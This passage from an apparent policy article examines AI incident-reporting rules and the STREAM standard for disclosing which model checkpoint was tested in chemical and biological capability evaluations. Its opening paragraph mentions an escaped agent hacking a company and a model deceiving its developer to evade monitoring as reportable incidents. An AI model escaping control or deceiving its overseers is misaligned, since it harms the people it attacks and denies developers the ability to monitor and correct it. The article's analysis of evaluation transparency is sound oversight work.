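California and New York avoid this difficulty because their incident rules also apply to internal use. A developer must report a *critical safety incident* to California within 15 days of discovering it, and to New York within 72 hours. But the definition is narrow. A hack by an escaped agent would count if it caused death or injury through loss of control, or if it caused catastrophic harm. It would also count if the model deceived its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increased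 catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If an agent broke into a company and stole some files, the incident might meet none of these conditions.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for a violation.

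## The STREAM standard: what a report must say about the version tested

California and New York don't require a developer to name the checkpoint it tested, and under the EU's Code of Practice developers give the full account to a regulator. A voluntary standard from August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, sets out what a developer should tell the public about benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Eight people wrote it, most of them at METR, SecureBio, Stanford or the research organisation GovAI. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

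STREAM has 28 criteria. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting its minimum requirements and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts.

The grade measures only how well a developer describes its tests. A developer could run a poor test, draw the wrong conclusion and still get full marks for describing both. A good grade therefore doesn't resolve complaints like the one in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, which says OpenAI never explained why it thought o3 lacked dangerous biological abilities despite the model's high scores.

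### Which version, and how far from the product?

Criterion 3(i) covers the version tested. For half a point, a developer must state which tested version was identical to the released one, or that none was. If it tested other versions too, it must state which had the full set of safeguards and which had fewer. For full credit, it must also label the versions in each test clearly and consistently and, if it never ran the test on the released version, estimate how the abilities of the tested and released versions differ.

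The sample answer in STREAM shows how easily a version label can be ambiguous. It dates the earliest version of an invented model, Apex 2.7, to 1/11/2024, the final version to 15/12/2024 and the release to 1/20/2025. The second date has the day first and the third has the month first, so the first could mean 1 November or 11 January. The earliest version could therefore be six weeks or eleven months older than the final one.

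The rule about estimating the difference has a more serious gap, because it applies only if the developer never tested the released version. Suppose a developer tests a six-week-old helpful-only version, which scores 55, and the released version, which scores 5 because it refuses most questions. The 55 is the only useful measure of the model's ability, but the rule doesn't require the developer to estimate what the last six weeks of training added. The Apex example has the same combination of versions. The grading rule should match STREAM's reporting template, which has a space for the expected difference beside every version that isn't identical to the release.

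Criterion 3(ii) covers safeguards, since a refusal can hide an ability. The developer must list the safeguards and state whether testers tried to get around them or used a version without them. For full credit, the developer must also state which safeguards each tested version had, how hard the testers tried to defeat them (or why they didn't try), and how far refusals affected the results.

The entry describing the version tested can be very short. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio labels its virology score "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" and notes that this checkpoint refused no questions. Only OpenAI could say whether Checkpoint 2 was the version it later sold.

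### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped develop STREAM, used it to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* All three reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed of their time.

For most tests, two of the three graders graded the report independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They were short of time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so only one of them graded its report before the meeting. The graders were applying their own standard, but they let the companies' safety teams comment before finalising the grades.

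Out of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight and at least partly met 16. No report met the other seven. (The total is probably 23 instead of 28 because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.)

The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and no single report came close to it on any test for which Reed and colleagues give a count. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for the Opus 4 report was 11 of 23, and for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report it was 5 of 19. None of the reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. None is sufficient for independent scrutiny under STREAM, which requires a report to satisfy every criterion.

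These totals don't show how well the developers identified their checkpoints. Reed and colleagues give their grades for that criterion, 3(i), in a chart and an attached spreadsheet, but don't discuss it in the article.

### An entry for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows which parts of an entry can be hard to fill in. The table gives a draft entry, based on what Anthropic disclosed, for the model's influenza score of 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold.

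| Requirement | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| 3(i): match with the release | Anthropic tested the final release candidate and several earlier snapshots |
| 3(i): full or reduced safeguards | Some earlier snapshots had full safety training and others were helpful-only |
| 3(i): estimated difference | Not required, because Anthropic also tested the final version |
| 3(i): label | The score of 0.79 came from [blank] |
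| 3(ii): safeguards behind this score | [Blank, because they depend on the snapshot] |
| 3(ii): getting around safeguards | Anthropic used helpful-only snapshots, which scored [blank], while the final version scored [blank] |
| 3(ii): refusals | Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked 1,000 transcripts from four snapshots, and the snapshot that scored 0.79 refused [blank] times |

The missing label matters because the score is close to the threshold. A score of 0.79 from a helpful-only snapshot is a reasonable estimate of what that snapshot could do, but if the tested version refused parts of the task, the underlying ability could be well above 0.8. Anthropic would probably get half a point for 3(i) on this test.

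Anthropic does better on another part of STREAM, which requires a developer to say whether it has published the highest score it obtained. The company could supply most of the missing information in a sentence or two by naming the snapshot and giving the final version's score beside it.

### Estimating the difference between two versions

STREAM acknowledges that no well-established method exists for estimating how much two versions differ, and accepts any that seems reasonable. The developer can run both versions on a benchmark that still has room for higher scores, describe how their training differed and what effect that probably had, or give a brief qualitative opinion.

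Readers can't easily check an opinion. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology research, from GPT-5.5. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gives no results for the new model's abilities outside biology, on the grounds that they are comparable to GPT-5.5's. OpenAI may well be right, since the extra training was small and focused on one field. But under 3(i), a developer could get full credit for a similar statement about a model's biology skills, where a mistake would matter far more.

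Measuring both versions is better if the test is hard enough. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test. As Reed and colleagues note, SecureBio later tested the two models in a harder format, where they had to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A developer that compared two checkpoints in the easier format could miss a nine-point gain.

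The test also needs enough questions. If two versions answer the same questions and get similar totals, the uncertainty depends on how often one is right where the other is wrong:

standard error of the difference ≈ √(share of questions with different results / number of questions)

Suppose two versions of a model get different results on 20 of 100 questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.5 points, so even if their totals are equal, the later version could be nine points better. With 400 questions and the same rate of disagreement, that margin shrinks to about 4.5 points. STREAM requires a margin of error for test scores but not for the estimated difference between versions. It should require both, because if the tested version scores five points below a threshold and the margin is nine points, the later version could be above the threshold.

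The grading has to stay the same for both versions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the same scoring rules and graders for any comparison. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU. Choosing prompts is harder, because a prompt that suits the earlier version may bring out less of the later version's ability.

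### Deadlines and secrets

A developer should be able to meet criterion 3(i) even shortly before a launch, because it doesn't require any new tests. A developer that tested only an old checkpoint can comply by saying so and giving its best estimate of the difference. STREAM's sample answers address many criteria in only a few sentences.

Retesting takes time, but *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a developer can reuse the tasks, the scoring rules and the evidence about anything that hasn't changed. If the model has changed materially, claims about its answers need new evidence, and the amount depends on the stakes and on how well outsiders can see what changed. If releases come too fast even for this reduced retesting, the proposed use may be impractical, but that doesn't "make evidence about an earlier model applicable by default".

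Naming a checkpoint gives an attacker almost no help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) assigns the models tested to its public tier, although the Forum notes that the tier may change with the result. Specific vulnerabilities belong in its private tier. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* takes a similar position. According to UK AISI's summary, it recommends that evaluators be as open as possible but withhold details such as weapons datasets and methods of defeating safeguards.

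Commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold how much the last weeks of training changed a model's score, though it is a better reason to withhold a description of that training, which could reveal a company's methods.

STREAM allows *third-party attestation* for details that a developer can't safely publish. The developer shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. The report then gets the same credit as if it had included the details. METR's October assessment of Anthropic worked in a similar way.

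The value of an attestation depends on the third party's access. A reviewer can judge whether the elicitation sounds thorough from a description, but would need the files or reliable hashes of them to confirm that the tested and released weights are identical. Companies accept outside checks in principle, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends them only "where appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to the developer.

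A cryptographic signature could tie a score to one particular file of weights and make it harder to attach that score to the wrong version, though it wouldn't improve a badly designed test. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined three vendors, including Amazon and Google, whose services let customers test models, and found that none signs its results.

### Adoption and rival proposals

Some 2026 system cards, such as those for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, report much of what 3(i) requires, though STREAM may not have influenced them.

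Anka Reuel, who criticised the missing details in the Astra card, helped develop an alternative to STREAM that doesn't depend on developers filling in a form. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) list STREAM among the frameworks that cover part of the problem, and object that most such formats remain proposals. Their software automatically gathers published results and flags what is missing. It covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results.

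At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the token limit, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of cases.

Automatic collection is much easier to scale up than a form, but it can't recover a version name that nobody published. It could also merge different versions. Reuel and colleagues treat "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as variants of one name, which their software maps to stable identifiers. If all three get the same identifier, the June 2023 snapshot (gpt-4-0613) will share an entry with versions that behaved very differently.

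The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies in much less detail. It records that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version, but not that AISI had tested an early snapshot of the same model.

Academic papers need a different form because academic researchers usually test a model that someone else built. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes one called VERSIO-AI, which would be used on its own only where no existing guideline applies, such as TRIPOD-LLM in medicine.

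STREAM grades a single document, so it also doesn't cover changes made after launch. Abraham and Bucknall score providers on whether an outsider can link the model in the API to a particular published safety test, and on whether the provider has a documented practice of retesting after updates. Both would have helped users of Claude Fable 5, because the model returned on 1 July with an added classifier, which would have made even a perfect June entry for 3(ii) out of date.
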